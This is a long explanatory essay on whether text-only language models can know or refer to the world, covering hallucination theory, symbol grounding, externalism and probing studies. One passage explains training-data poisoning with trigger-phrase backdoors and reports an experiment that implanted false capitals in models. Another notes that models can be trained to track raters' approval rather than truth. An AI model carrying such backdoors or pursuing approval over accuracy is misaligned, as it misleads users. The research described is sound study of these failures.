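# Can AI systems know what is true of the world without senses of their own, and what happens when their training data is false?

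## What does it mean for a system without senses to know something about the world?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Its developers fit it to a very large body of writing, and nearly everything it can output about the world comes from there. People also learn a good deal from what others have said or written, a source philosophers call testimony. Most people who know the boiling point of water, for example, learned it from a teacher or a book and have never measured it. But a pupil who doubts the teacher can go and boil some water. People have a sensorium, a set of senses through which signals from the world reach them directly, and a model that learned from text alone has none.

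Whether a model without senses can know anything about water depends partly on how developers build it and partly on what we mean by "know". The same is true of what happens to its answers if the text it learned from was wrong.

### How developers make a language model

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the words "At sea level, water boils at", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a model that predicts the next token also defines a probability distribution over whole documents, since a document's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

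Pretraining is the first and largest stage. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that real text becomes as probable as possible. The quantity it reduces is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

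Here *x* is a piece of text drawn from the training distribution *p*, and p̂(*x*) is the probability the model gives it. If the next token in the training text is "100", the penalty (with natural logarithms) is about 0.1 when the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gave 0.01.

The distribution *p* in the formula describes what people wrote, not the temperature of any water. Suppose that, among otherwise identical sentences in the corpus, 95 per cent give 100 °C and 5 per cent give 90 °C. The loss is then lowest when the model assigns a probability of 95 per cent to 100 °C and 5 per cent to 90 °C, whichever figure is right. The loss measures how closely the model matches the text, and it reflects the truth only as far as the text does.

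Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and then reward some outputs over others, often according to human raters' preferences. Kalai and colleagues note that this stage reduces some errors the model copied from its data, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, observes that training on raters' approval can make a model track approval very accurately without improving its claims about anything else. By contrast, when the reward comes from running a computer program or checking a proof, training does include a real test of the answer, at least for what the test covers.

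A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so a model that answers a question about water from its parameters alone is relying on its training. With retrieval, software looks up documents when the user asks the question and adds them to the model's input. A chemistry handbook supplied this way can correct a figure that the model learned wrongly. The retrieved text is still testimony, though more recent, and Reynolds lists ordinary ways in which retrieval fails, such as an out-of-date index, a record cut off at the wrong place, or a passage that matches the question's wording but doesn't answer it.

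Many current systems also take images and audio, and receive results from calculators, databases and instruments. For them, "without senses" describes a way of learning and would be a poor description of the product. Reynolds treats the text-only system as a limiting case, a baseline for asking what a camera or a tool adds for a given task. If a system with a camera answers the boiling-point question without any picture of a thermometer, the camera gives it no advantage on that question.

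### Reference, tracking and checking

Philosophers usually start from the view that knowledge requires at least a true belief with some justification. Most epistemologists hold that nobody can know what is false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. Whether a language model has beliefs is contested. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that it does, but still assesses its outputs as knowledge claims because users treat them as informative. This approach seems sensible, but it leaves open what one should assess. Discussions often fail to separate three questions: whether the model's words refer to anything, whether its claims track the truth, and whether it can check them.

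Referential grounding is the relation by which a word or internal state is about a particular thing in the world. When a model outputs "water boils at 100 °C", is "water" about the liquid in kettles, or is it only a mark that often appears near "boils"? This is a version of the symbol grounding problem. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a model's words may well refer, because its inputs are strings of text with natural histories that can connect a word to a thing. The history of "water", for example, includes many people who used the word for the liquid they drank and boiled.

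Even if an AI system's words refer to things in the world, that doesn't show that the system knows anything about them, because a false sentence has to be about something too. "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level" is about water, and it is false because water boils at about 100 °C there.

Truth-tracking is a stronger demand. It requires a system to hold or assert its claims in a way that would change if the facts were different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that, on his account, someone knows a proposition by a certain method only if they would not believe it by that method if it were false. The test applies to a language model if we replace "believe" with "assert". If water at sea level boiled at 90 °C, cooks and chemists would have measured and recorded that temperature, and a model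 trained on their writing would output 90. By this test, a text-only model can track the boiling point of water through other people's measurements.

Now suppose a user at an altitude of 1,905 metres asks how hot the boiling kettle in the kitchen is, without mentioning the altitude. Water boils at about 93.4 °C there because the air pressure is lower. If the model answers 100 °C because texts about kettles usually give that number, it would have given the same answer at any altitude, so the answer doesn't depend on anything about this kettle. *The Polite Liar* draws the same contrast between "The capital of France is Paris" and the equally fluent "Your package arrives Tuesday" from a system with no access to the tracking data.

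Nozick tied his condition to a method because someone who sees that a thing is true might have believed it from hearsay even if it were false. Baumann's *Is Knowledge Safe?* repeats the best-known case. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well, but if he had been ill or dead, others would have told her that he was well. Her belief tracks the truth because she formed it by sight, and it would not have done so if she had relied on her relatives. A text-only model is like a grandmother who never gets the visit and has only her relatives' word. Whether her belief tracks the truth then depends on whether they would have told her the truth.

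Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely to mean any patterned support for getting things right, without Nozick's counterfactual condition. The stricter sense is more useful here because it suggests an experiment in which we change either the fact or only the text, and see which one the answer follows.

Checking concerns what a system can do about an error once it has made one. Reynolds calls this capacity corrective control and divides it into five conditions. If a system makes a claim about the water in a kettle, information about the actual water must reach it (target access). The system must be able to register a mismatch between its claim and that information (detectability). The information must not simply repeat the mistake (independence). The mismatch must be specific enough to show what needs changing (attribution), and the system must then be able to improve its answer (uptake).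 All five conditions have to hold along one connected path. If a monitor correctly reports that a thermometer has drifted but everyone ignores the alert, the arrangement as a whole has no corrective control.

A check on a claim is independent if its errors come from a different source than the claim's errors. Asking a model the same question ten times and taking the majority answer tests whether its answers agree. If the training text put the boiling point at 90 °C, all ten answers may repeat that error. A user who replies with a thermometer reading provides an independent check, and the model may correct itself for the rest of the conversation. But its parameters don't change, so the next user gets the old answer.

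Reynolds also uses the term "derivative answerability" for what text-only systems do have. The corpus contains the results of past corrections, such as revised tables and retracted figures, and training can carry their effects into the model. This holds only where people made those corrections to match the facts. A large body of propaganda also shows signs of constant revision, but its editors were correcting it to match the party line.

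A system can have some of these three properties without the others. A text-only model trained on a sound corpus can refer to water and track its boiling point at sea level, but it has no way to check that figure or the temperature of a particular kettle. If the corpus were full of false statements about boiling, the model would still refer to water but would no longer track the truth. Connecting that misinformed model to a working thermometer would let it check a claim it currently gets wrong. A thermometer alone tracks temperature very well but has no words that refer to anything. So showing that a model's words have meaning doesn't establish that its answers are reliable, and those answers can be true even if the model cannot observe the world.

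### Ways in which training text can be false

Corruption is any false or altered content in training data, whether accidental or deliberate. The simplest kind is random error, such as when a typist writes 10 °C for 100 °C or a scanner misreads a table. These mistakes produce different wrong figures, so the right one usually remains the most frequent.

When people share a misconception, they make the same mistake. Many would say that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, and a model that has learned to predict their sentences will reproduce the error. Researchers call such outputs imitative falsehoods, a term that Kalai and Vempala cite among the standard explanations for why models produce untruths. A whole body of text can also contain coherent error, a set of falsehoods that follow one consistent rule or story. If every temperature in a corpus were ten degrees too low, the statements would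 be consistent with one another, and comparing the texts wouldn't expose the error.

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change how a model behaves. Often the attacker ties the change to a particular phrase, called a trigger. For example, the model might give the boiling point of water as 100 °C normally, but give a different figure when the phrase appears in the prompt. This behaviour is called a backdoor, and ordinary testing tends to miss it because testers don't know the phrase.

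In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) study untriggered misinformation, which is false content from training that affects a model's answers whatever the prompt. They further trained eight models on text with false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and compared each with a model trained on the same text with the true capitals. With 1,000 false statements per country, the models scored the false capital above the true one on 95.8 to 100 per cent of direct probes. The falsehood carried over into decisions much less often.

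A falsehood can enter training data without anyone aiming it at a model. Tian and Rizoiu also use Facebook posts from January 2020 which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires. Police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The posts were meant to persuade human readers, but a developer who collects web text can still pick them up. A popular misconception has the same effect on a model as a planted falsehood without a trigger. The two differ in who put the text there and why, which matters mainly to someone trying to find it.

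### Errors that no false text put there

Hallucination, the usual name for a plausible falsehood that a model produces, should be distinguished from bad data, which people often blame for it. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model that they describe as state-of-the-art, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it output 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

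The model could have made this error even if its training text contained no false biography. It had no birthday to copy, so it produced the kind of text that usually follows the word "birthday".

Kalai and Vempala turned this into a theorem that holds even if every sentence in the training data is true. The theorem concerns calibrated models and arbitrary facts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecast a 30 per cent chance. A calibrated language model gives kinds of statement about as much probability as they have in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Arbitrary facts are those that no rule lets you work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch, or the reading a certain hiker took from a certain pot on a certain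 day.

The reasoning goes roughly as follows. Count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. By an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate, their share of the data approximates how much of the next batch of text would consist of facts that the data has never contained. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for statements it has not seen. But it has no way to tell the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous (for any one person there are 364 wrong birthdays). So nearly all of the reserved probability lands on falsehoods. In short:

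$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\gtrsim\; \text{share of facts seen exactly once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration}$$

with some further terms that are small for large training sets. In the example that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the data, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Country capitals, which appear over and over, rarely cause trouble. Nor should the boiling point of water at sea level. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found the predicted pattern in controlled simulations, where hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. When they deliberately disturbed calibration by giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the examples, hallucination in some cases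 fell by half.

Giving up calibration solves the problem only in part, according to Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*. Within the same mathematical framework, they show that the risk of false statements depends on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. As long as it produces new statements, it will very probably produce false ones, and more data alone doesn't remove the problem. However, the framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is about right for birthdays, but a model that has learned how the boiling point of water varies with pressure can give a correct figure for a mountain that no text mentions. The theorem is strongest where there is no pattern to learn, and it shouldn't be read as a claim about everything a model outputs.

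A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses, and post-training can teach it to, so hallucination isn't inevitable, despite the title of the original paper. Kalai and colleagues think models decline less often than they could because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. They report that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini was wrong more than three-quarters of the time and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

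The framework of Das and Srivastava also distinguishes hallucination from corruption unusually sharply. It defines a "fact" as whatever the source of the training text contains, so a model that repeats a falsehood from its source is not hallucinating. That is an odd use of "fact", but it matches a practical difference. Removing false documents does not help with the birthday that appeared once or never. Teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure does help there, but it offers little protection against a boiling point of 90 °C that appeared a thousand times in its training data, because that much repetition can make the model highly confident in the wrong answer.

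## Can words learned only from text refer to things in the world?

Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model's words may refer to things, in reply to an argument that predates today's language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a machine's symbols could have a meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning people read into them. Thirty years later, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked much the same question about language models.

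### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad's argument was directed at symbol systems, programs that combine arbitrary tokens using explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the tokens as standing for horses or chess pieces, but the rules would work the same way if nobody did.

Harnad imagined someone who has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. She looks up a word and finds only other Chinese words, which she then has to look up too. If she already speaks English, the task is hard but perhaps possible, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar using their first language and their experience of the world. If she has no first language, Harnad thought the task was impossible, and he compared a purely symbolic machine to this second case.

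Harnad's own solution was to tie a basic stock of words to the senses. Someone who sees many horses retains something of the shapes they cast on the retina, and can judge how alike two animals look. She also learns which features separate horses from donkeys and mules, and "horse" becomes her name for whatever has those features. She can then learn other words by description. In his example, someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" through the senses can learn "zebra" from a definition. He therefore claimed only that some words need their own sensory contact, but a text-only model has no words learned that way.

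Harnad hoped that neural networks would link symbols to the senses. A language model is a neural network, but it computes with vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of what he called symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that using vectors doesn't obviously help, because a text-only model's vectors capture statistical relations among tokens and, as far as we can tell, nothing else.

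They also retell Bender and Koller's 2020 thought experiment. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands talk by telegraph over an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen a coconut, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its messages may look sensible, but intuitively they mean nothing beyond what the castaways read into them.

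Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail when a castaway asked about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they dropped the prediction from their version. A model's training text also contains far more about catapults than two castaways would ever telegraph. But good answers don't settle whether the messages mean anything. In the revised story, the castaways may never notice that the octopus has replaced one of them, and readers can still have the intuition that its messages lack meaning.

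Put together, the dictionary and the octopus give roughly this argument:

1. A text-only model receives nothing but strings of words.
2. All that anyone can learn from such strings is how words relate to one another.
3. Those relations don't determine what any word is about.
4. A system's words refer only if the system has had some contact of its own with things in the world.

A text-only model's words would then refer to nothing until a person reads them. Bender and Koller also define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker wants to communicate, and the octopus doesn't want to tell anyone anything about coconuts. That may be a good reason to deny that it is communicating, but whether the word "coconut" in its message is about coconuts is a narrower question.

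Those who reject the conclusion disagree about where the argument fails. Some deny that text captures only how words relate to other words. Others think these relations are enough for meaning. Still others accept that they aren't enough but deny that a system needs its own contact with the world.

### Words with a history

Externalism about reference is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises Saul Kripke's account of how this works for names, in which someone names a thing once and a chain of speakers passes the name on. This is how people today can refer to Napoleon without having met him. Hilary Putnam made a related point about common nouns. A speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because other people in the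 community can tell them apart.

Putnam also imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical composition. In 1750 nobody could have analysed either liquid. An English speaker and her double on that planet might have had the same things in their heads, yet she was talking about the liquid on Earth and her double about the liquid on the other planet. Similarly, if one language model learned from her letters and another from her double's, the two models could have identical parameters and "water" would still refer to different liquids, if it referred at all.

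For an externalist, then, the strings that a model receives are already linked to things in the world. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, explains that on Mandelkern and Linzen's view, the links that matter are between a whole community's use of a word and the thing it refers to, regardless of what any one speaker has experienced. Koch (2025), whom Rhee also discusses, argues that a model's proper names can inherit their reference from the training data through a chain of the kind Kripke described.

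The first of two serious objections concerns a condition Kripke attached to his chain. Whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. If the condition requires an intention in the full sense, it is doubtful that a language model can meet it. If it only requires continuing the existing use, a model meets it rather well, since pretraining penalises departures from the way people have used the word. Kripke had human speakers in mind and didn't need to choose between these readings.

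The other objection comes from Harnad's side. A person who has never seen Napoleon has seen men, hats and horses, and understands descriptions of him in those terms. She is like the English speaker with the Chinese dictionary, whereas the model is like someone with no first language to fall back on. The externalist can answer that "man", "hat" and "horse" also reach the model through chains of use, as "Napoleon" does. That seems right for each word taken separately. But the elm and the black hole only show that a speaker can do without contact for some words. The two sides still differ mainly on whether a speaker could do without it for all words at once.

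### Brains in vats and thinkers without senses

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam applied externalism to an old sceptical worry. He described a brain that has always floated in a vat while a computer sends it the signals that a body's senses would have sent. He stipulated that the apparatus came about by chance, so nobody who had ever seen a tree helped make it. When the brain thinks "there is a tree", its word "tree" doesn't refer to trees, because no tree has ever influenced its use of the word. At most the word refers to something in the simulation. Putnam concluded that the thought "I am a brain in a vat" can't be true, since a brain in a vat wouldn't be thinking about real vats.

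A text-only model is in nearly the opposite position to a brain in a vat, which has a full stream of apparent experience but no causal link to trees. The model has no sensory input, but the text it learned from exists because people saw trees and wrote about them. If causal links fix what words refer to, the model has a better claim than the brain to be talking about trees.

Putnam would probably not have agreed. In the same book he considers a machine that can chat about apples but has no senses, and denies that it refers to them. He allows that its makers may have dealt with apples, but thinks the connection too weak, because the machine would go on talking in the same way if every apple disappeared. That is also true of a model that answers from fixed parameters. But people still refer to the dodo, even though it is extinct. A machine that can't detect the disappearance of apples fails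 to track the truth about them, but its word "apple" may still refer to them. Also, a model's use of "apple" derives from a huge number of people's uses of the word, which is a much closer connection than having makers who have dealt with apples.

David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that a being that never had any senses, which he calls a pure thinker, could still think, for example about mathematics. So, contrary to some critics, the lack of senses doesn't by itself show that a language model can't think or understand, though Chalmers doesn't infer that current models do. Thinking about water is a harder case than mathematics. On Putnam's reasoning, a pure thinker with no link to rivers, or to anyone who had seen one, would have no way to think about water. Externalism allows a pure thinker to have such a link, but only through other people.

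### Renaming the cities

Perhaps a model doesn't need the history, because the relations among words are enough. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) suggests that meanings "may very well be grounded in other symbols". Piantadosi and Hill, whom Xie and Alanwar cite, similarly argue that a system's internal states get their meaning from how they relate to one another. The standard objection is Putnam's permutation argument, which can be explained with an example of three cities.

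A short text might read, "Lisbon lies west of Vienna. Vienna lies west of Kyiv. Lisbon lies west of Kyiv." If we replace Lisbon with Vienna, Vienna with Kyiv, and Kyiv with Lisbon, it becomes "Vienna lies west of Kyiv. Kyiv lies west of Lisbon. Vienna lies west of Lisbon." Both texts have the same pattern, so a learner that has only the pattern would draw the same map from either, with the labels moved around. Nothing in the pattern shows which label belongs to which city.

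One might reply that the second text is simply false, since Kyiv doesn't lie west of Lisbon. But this takes the meaning of "lies west of" for granted, and the learner has to get that from the text as well. Putnam's argument leaves the text alone and shifts the interpretation of all its words together:

| Expression | Usual reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Lisbon" | Lisbon | Vienna |
| "Vienna" | Vienna | Kyiv |
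| "Kyiv" | Kyiv | Lisbon |
| "lies west of" | Lisbon–Vienna, Vienna–Kyiv, Lisbon–Kyiv | Vienna–Kyiv, Kyiv–Lisbon, Vienna–Lisbon |

"Lisbon lies west of Vienna" is true on both readings, because the pair Vienna–Kyiv is on the shifted list. "Kyiv lies west of Lisbon" is false on both. In general, let π be the function that moves each city to its replacement, and let *R* be the set of pairs that a relation holds between. We define the shifted relation by moving both members of every pair:

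$$R^{\pi} = \{(\pi(a), \pi(b)) : (a,b) \in R\}$$

Then (*a*, *b*) is in *R* exactly when (π(*a*), π(*b*)) is in *R*<sup>π</sup>, so every sentence keeps its truth value. Adding more text doesn't change this. If we add "Lisbon is a port", we shift the reading of "is a port" by π too, and the new sentence also keeps its truth value. Structure alone therefore fixes what the words refer to only up to a renaming of this kind.

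The mathematician Max Newman made a similar objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell held that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from science. Newman replied that any collection of things can be arranged to have any structure, provided there are enough of them, so knowing only that the world has a certain structure means knowing little more than how many things it contains. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Newman when they discuss experiments in which a model's vectors for colours or countries match real colours or real geography. They accept the match as evidence about what text contains, but deny that it makes the vectors refer to colours or countries, because mappings between two sets are too easy to find. They allow a possible exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may be only their role among other words.

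The permutation argument shows that something outside the text must help fix what words refer to, but it doesn't show that much help is needed. If "lies west of" has its usual meaning, only one of the six ways of assigning the three names to the three cities makes the whole text true, so fixing that phrase also fixes the names. A real corpus is far less symmetrical than this example, so a few words with a secure connection to the world could probably fix what many others refer to. The philosopher David Lewis argued that the ordinary relation of lying west is more natural than its shifted counterpart, and that this favours the usual reading. Both replies rely on something outside the text.

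### Five kinds of grounding and two conditions

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with the critics that relations among words aren't enough, but they deny that a system needs direct contact with the world. To show this, they first separate five things that researchers call grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation to what it is about, as "Paris" connects to the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as "football" to the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick. Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried". Communicative grounding is what two people do when they make sure they have understood each other. Epistemic grounding connects an expression to a store of facts, as in MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that checked a patient's symptoms against a set of medical rules.

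They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, since the other kinds connect one representation to another without explaining how any of them refers to the world. They say this even of grounding in the senses. They imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth, and a network that learns from millions of these recordings to predict what comes next. The network would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could ask for, but like a language model, it would be learning from records of other people's dealings with the world. Harnad made a similar point when he wrote that a sensory copy of a horse no more means a horse than the image in a camera does.

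Coelho Mollo and Millière base their positive account on theories of how brain states come to represent things. In a post on the 2026 version of their paper, they give two conditions. The first is that an internal state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire, and a representation must be able to be wrong. So the state must also have a history of selection, meaning that evolution, learning or training kept it because carrying that information was useful. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges because this helped our ancestors. If one of them fires when no edge is there, it misrepresents the scene, because it has failed to do what evolution selected it for.

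On this account, text-only models can meet the informational condition because people wrote the text under the influence of the things they wrote about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can still think about it. The selection condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards only a match with the text. So Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to fine-tuning, in which developers reward accurate answers. States that help the model give true answers survive this training because of the information they carry, and so acquire the function of carrying it. A state can have this function without performing it reliably. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator, but their alarm states still represent predators.

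Reynolds's point that fine-tuning can make a model track raters' approval rather than truth applies here too, since a rater usually compares two answers on a screen without examining what they describe, such as uranium. For plain factual questions, though, raters' judgements still depend indirectly on the facts. This may be enough for reference, since a state can have a function without performing it reliably, but it would be a poor basis for trusting the answers.

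The account also seems to imply that a model's words could begin to refer only when fine-tuning starts, although the model outputs many of the same sentences before and after. Coelho Mollo and Millière soften this by tentatively suggesting that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough for reference. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game encode the position of the pieces, and these encodings affect their outputs. But a text about France doesn't determine the facts about France as completely as a list of moves determines the position on the board.

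In a comment under the post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also select the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller for guiding successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is. I expect a defender of the theory to accept that the controller represents temperature in some minimal way. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states with content doesn't amount to understanding language or having a mind, which makes their conclusion easier to accept but less exciting than it first sounds.

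### Solved, circumvented or still open

Philosophers haven't settled the matter since. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding bears on the problem, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent it. On their view, models have no direct access to the world and use content that people have already grounded.

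They set this out as a diagram with two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable writing and interprets it, and a separate arrow stands for her own experience. On the model's route, she types a prompt, the model produces tokens, and she interprets those. No arrow for experience appears on that route. For a person in situation *h*, the model's answer counts as sound if

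$$P_{\mathrm{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\mathrm{human}}(h)$$

where the left side is the set of claims she takes from the output, and the right side is the set that an ideally placed person could draw from reliable content. Anything outside the right-hand set counts as a hallucination. A claim can pass this test and still be false, if the human content was false to begin with.

An externalist could accept nearly all of this. Both sides think that people made the original connection to the world and that the model depends on it. Floridi and his co-authors call the result circumvention, whereas Koch would call it inheritance. The diagram can't settle the disagreement, because it shows the output gaining meaning only when the user interprets it, which is the point in dispute. A pupil who learns about Napoleon from a textbook also relies on content that others have grounded, but unlike the model, she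 has experience of other things. The disagreement is therefore still about whether a system needs some contact of its own with the world.

Rhee accepts the externalist chain but argues that it is not enough to explain what a model does with a name. Chains of use connect the word "Paris" to a city in France and to another in Texas, and a model usually keeps the two apart. Rhee proposes that a name comes with a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections through which speakers converge on one thing. People build such profiles partly from perception and memory, while a model has only the traces these leave in language, which training turns into numerical relations spread across many parameters. Rhee cites features inside models that respond to particular entities as indirect evidence.

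That usefully explains how a model selects the right Paris, but it doesn't replace the chain, because a profile inside a model is one more structure, and someone could consistently rename everything in it. Rhee still traces grounding to people's dealings with the world and claims only a derivative kind of reference for models.

The externalist case looks fairly strong for the words in a model's output, because they belong to a public language. But the word "Napoleon" in a printed encyclopedia also refers to Napoleon, even though the encyclopedia has no thoughts about him. It is more doubtful whether a model's internal states are about anything in their own right, and the answer depends on theories of representation that philosophers devised for animals.

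### Reference without truth

Even if a model's words refer to things in the world, its answers can still be false. Kripke noted that many people have heard only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, when the credit really belongs to Richard Dedekind. When these people repeat the claim, they are saying something false about Peano rather than something true about Dedekind, and they can do so only because "Peano" refers to Peano. Likewise, if a model outputs a wrong boiling point for water, the answer is false about water only because "water" refers to water. Philosophers who disagree about when testimony yields knowledge can agree that false testimony is about something.

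Consistent falsehoods complicate this. Suppose a developer swaps "Paris" and "Berlin" throughout a corpus before training, much as researchers have swapped names in Wikipedia text. The model then outputs "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin". We could say that it has the facts wrong, or that it has them right and uses "Berlin" as its word for Paris. Either way, the sentence will mislead readers who use the names in the ordinary way. The model's parameters are the same on both descriptions, so inspecting them won't settle which is correct, and an externalist would have to look at where the words came from.

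## How much of the perceptible world can be recovered from text alone?

John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought that a blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might repeat the sentence correctly and still suppose that "yellow" described how the petals feel. Researchers can use language models to test a version of this claim without first deciding what a model's words refer to. They can measure how well the patterns a model has learned from text match the patterns people get through their senses.

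### Maps and colour wheels

Researchers can use a linear probe to test whether a language model represents where places are. When the model processes the word "Lisbon", each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher collects these lists for many places and looks for one set of weights that turns each list into a latitude and a longitude by multiplying and adding. If the weights also work for places the researcher didn't use to choose them, the activations contain information about location in a fairly simple form.

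Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed Llama-2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran each name through the model, saved the activations at its last token, and chose the weights *W* by

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

Here *A* holds the activations, one row per name, and *Y* holds the true coordinates or dates. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the sample. Such probes could predict approximate locations and dates from the activations. *More than Correlation* (2023) describes similar maps in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, with more spatial information in the later layers.

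Researchers fit the probe using the places' true coordinates, so the probe's link to the globe comes from outside the model. The model contributes the arrangement of the places relative to one another. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses this information when it answers a question. To show that it does, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

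Representational similarity analysis needs no fitting. The researcher takes a set of items, measures how far apart each pair is for the model, does the same for people, and correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\text{score} = \rho\big(d_{\text{model}}(i,j),\; d_{\text{human}}(i,j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i, j$$

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is 1 if both lists put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Most people find red closer to orange than to green, and a model scores higher if its distances follow the same order.

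In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how text-only models such as BERT represent colour words with how people perceive the colours. They found a partial match, and thought a complete match unlikely because people's use of colour words depends on much besides perception. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave models a few examples that tied words to something outside ordinary prose, such as colour names with their numerical codes, or "left" in a small grid typed as text. The largest model, GPT-3, could extend some of these links to words missing from the examples, while smaller models struggled. This fits the idea that a few words securely connected to the world can help fix the meanings of many others.

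In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge the similarity of pairs of pitches, loudness levels, colours, consonants, tastes and timbres. The models received the stimuli as text, such as a hex code for a colour. Their judgments correlated significantly with people's in all six domains. The colour judgments reproduced the colour wheel, and the pitch judgments produced a spiral on which notes an octave apart lie close together. Marjieh and colleagues treat the results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, since a better model might extract more. This reasoning holds only for models that learned from language alone, which is doubtful for GPT-4.

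These early studies chose domains with a tidy structure that people have written about at length. Atlases print coordinates for places, and web designers write hex codes for colors. People write less systematically about the smell of a flower, the feel of its petals, or how someone bends down to pick it.

### Ratings for 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test so far, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used two existing collections of human ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on dimensions such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses (including the sense of the body's internal state) and through actions of five body parts. The two collections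 share 4,442 words.

Xu and colleagues gave four models nearly the same instructions that the human raters had received. On the Lancaster questions, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience". The models were therefore predicting what people report, which is a reasonable test of how much information about the senses a model can recover from its training, but a good score wouldn't mean that the model experiences anything.

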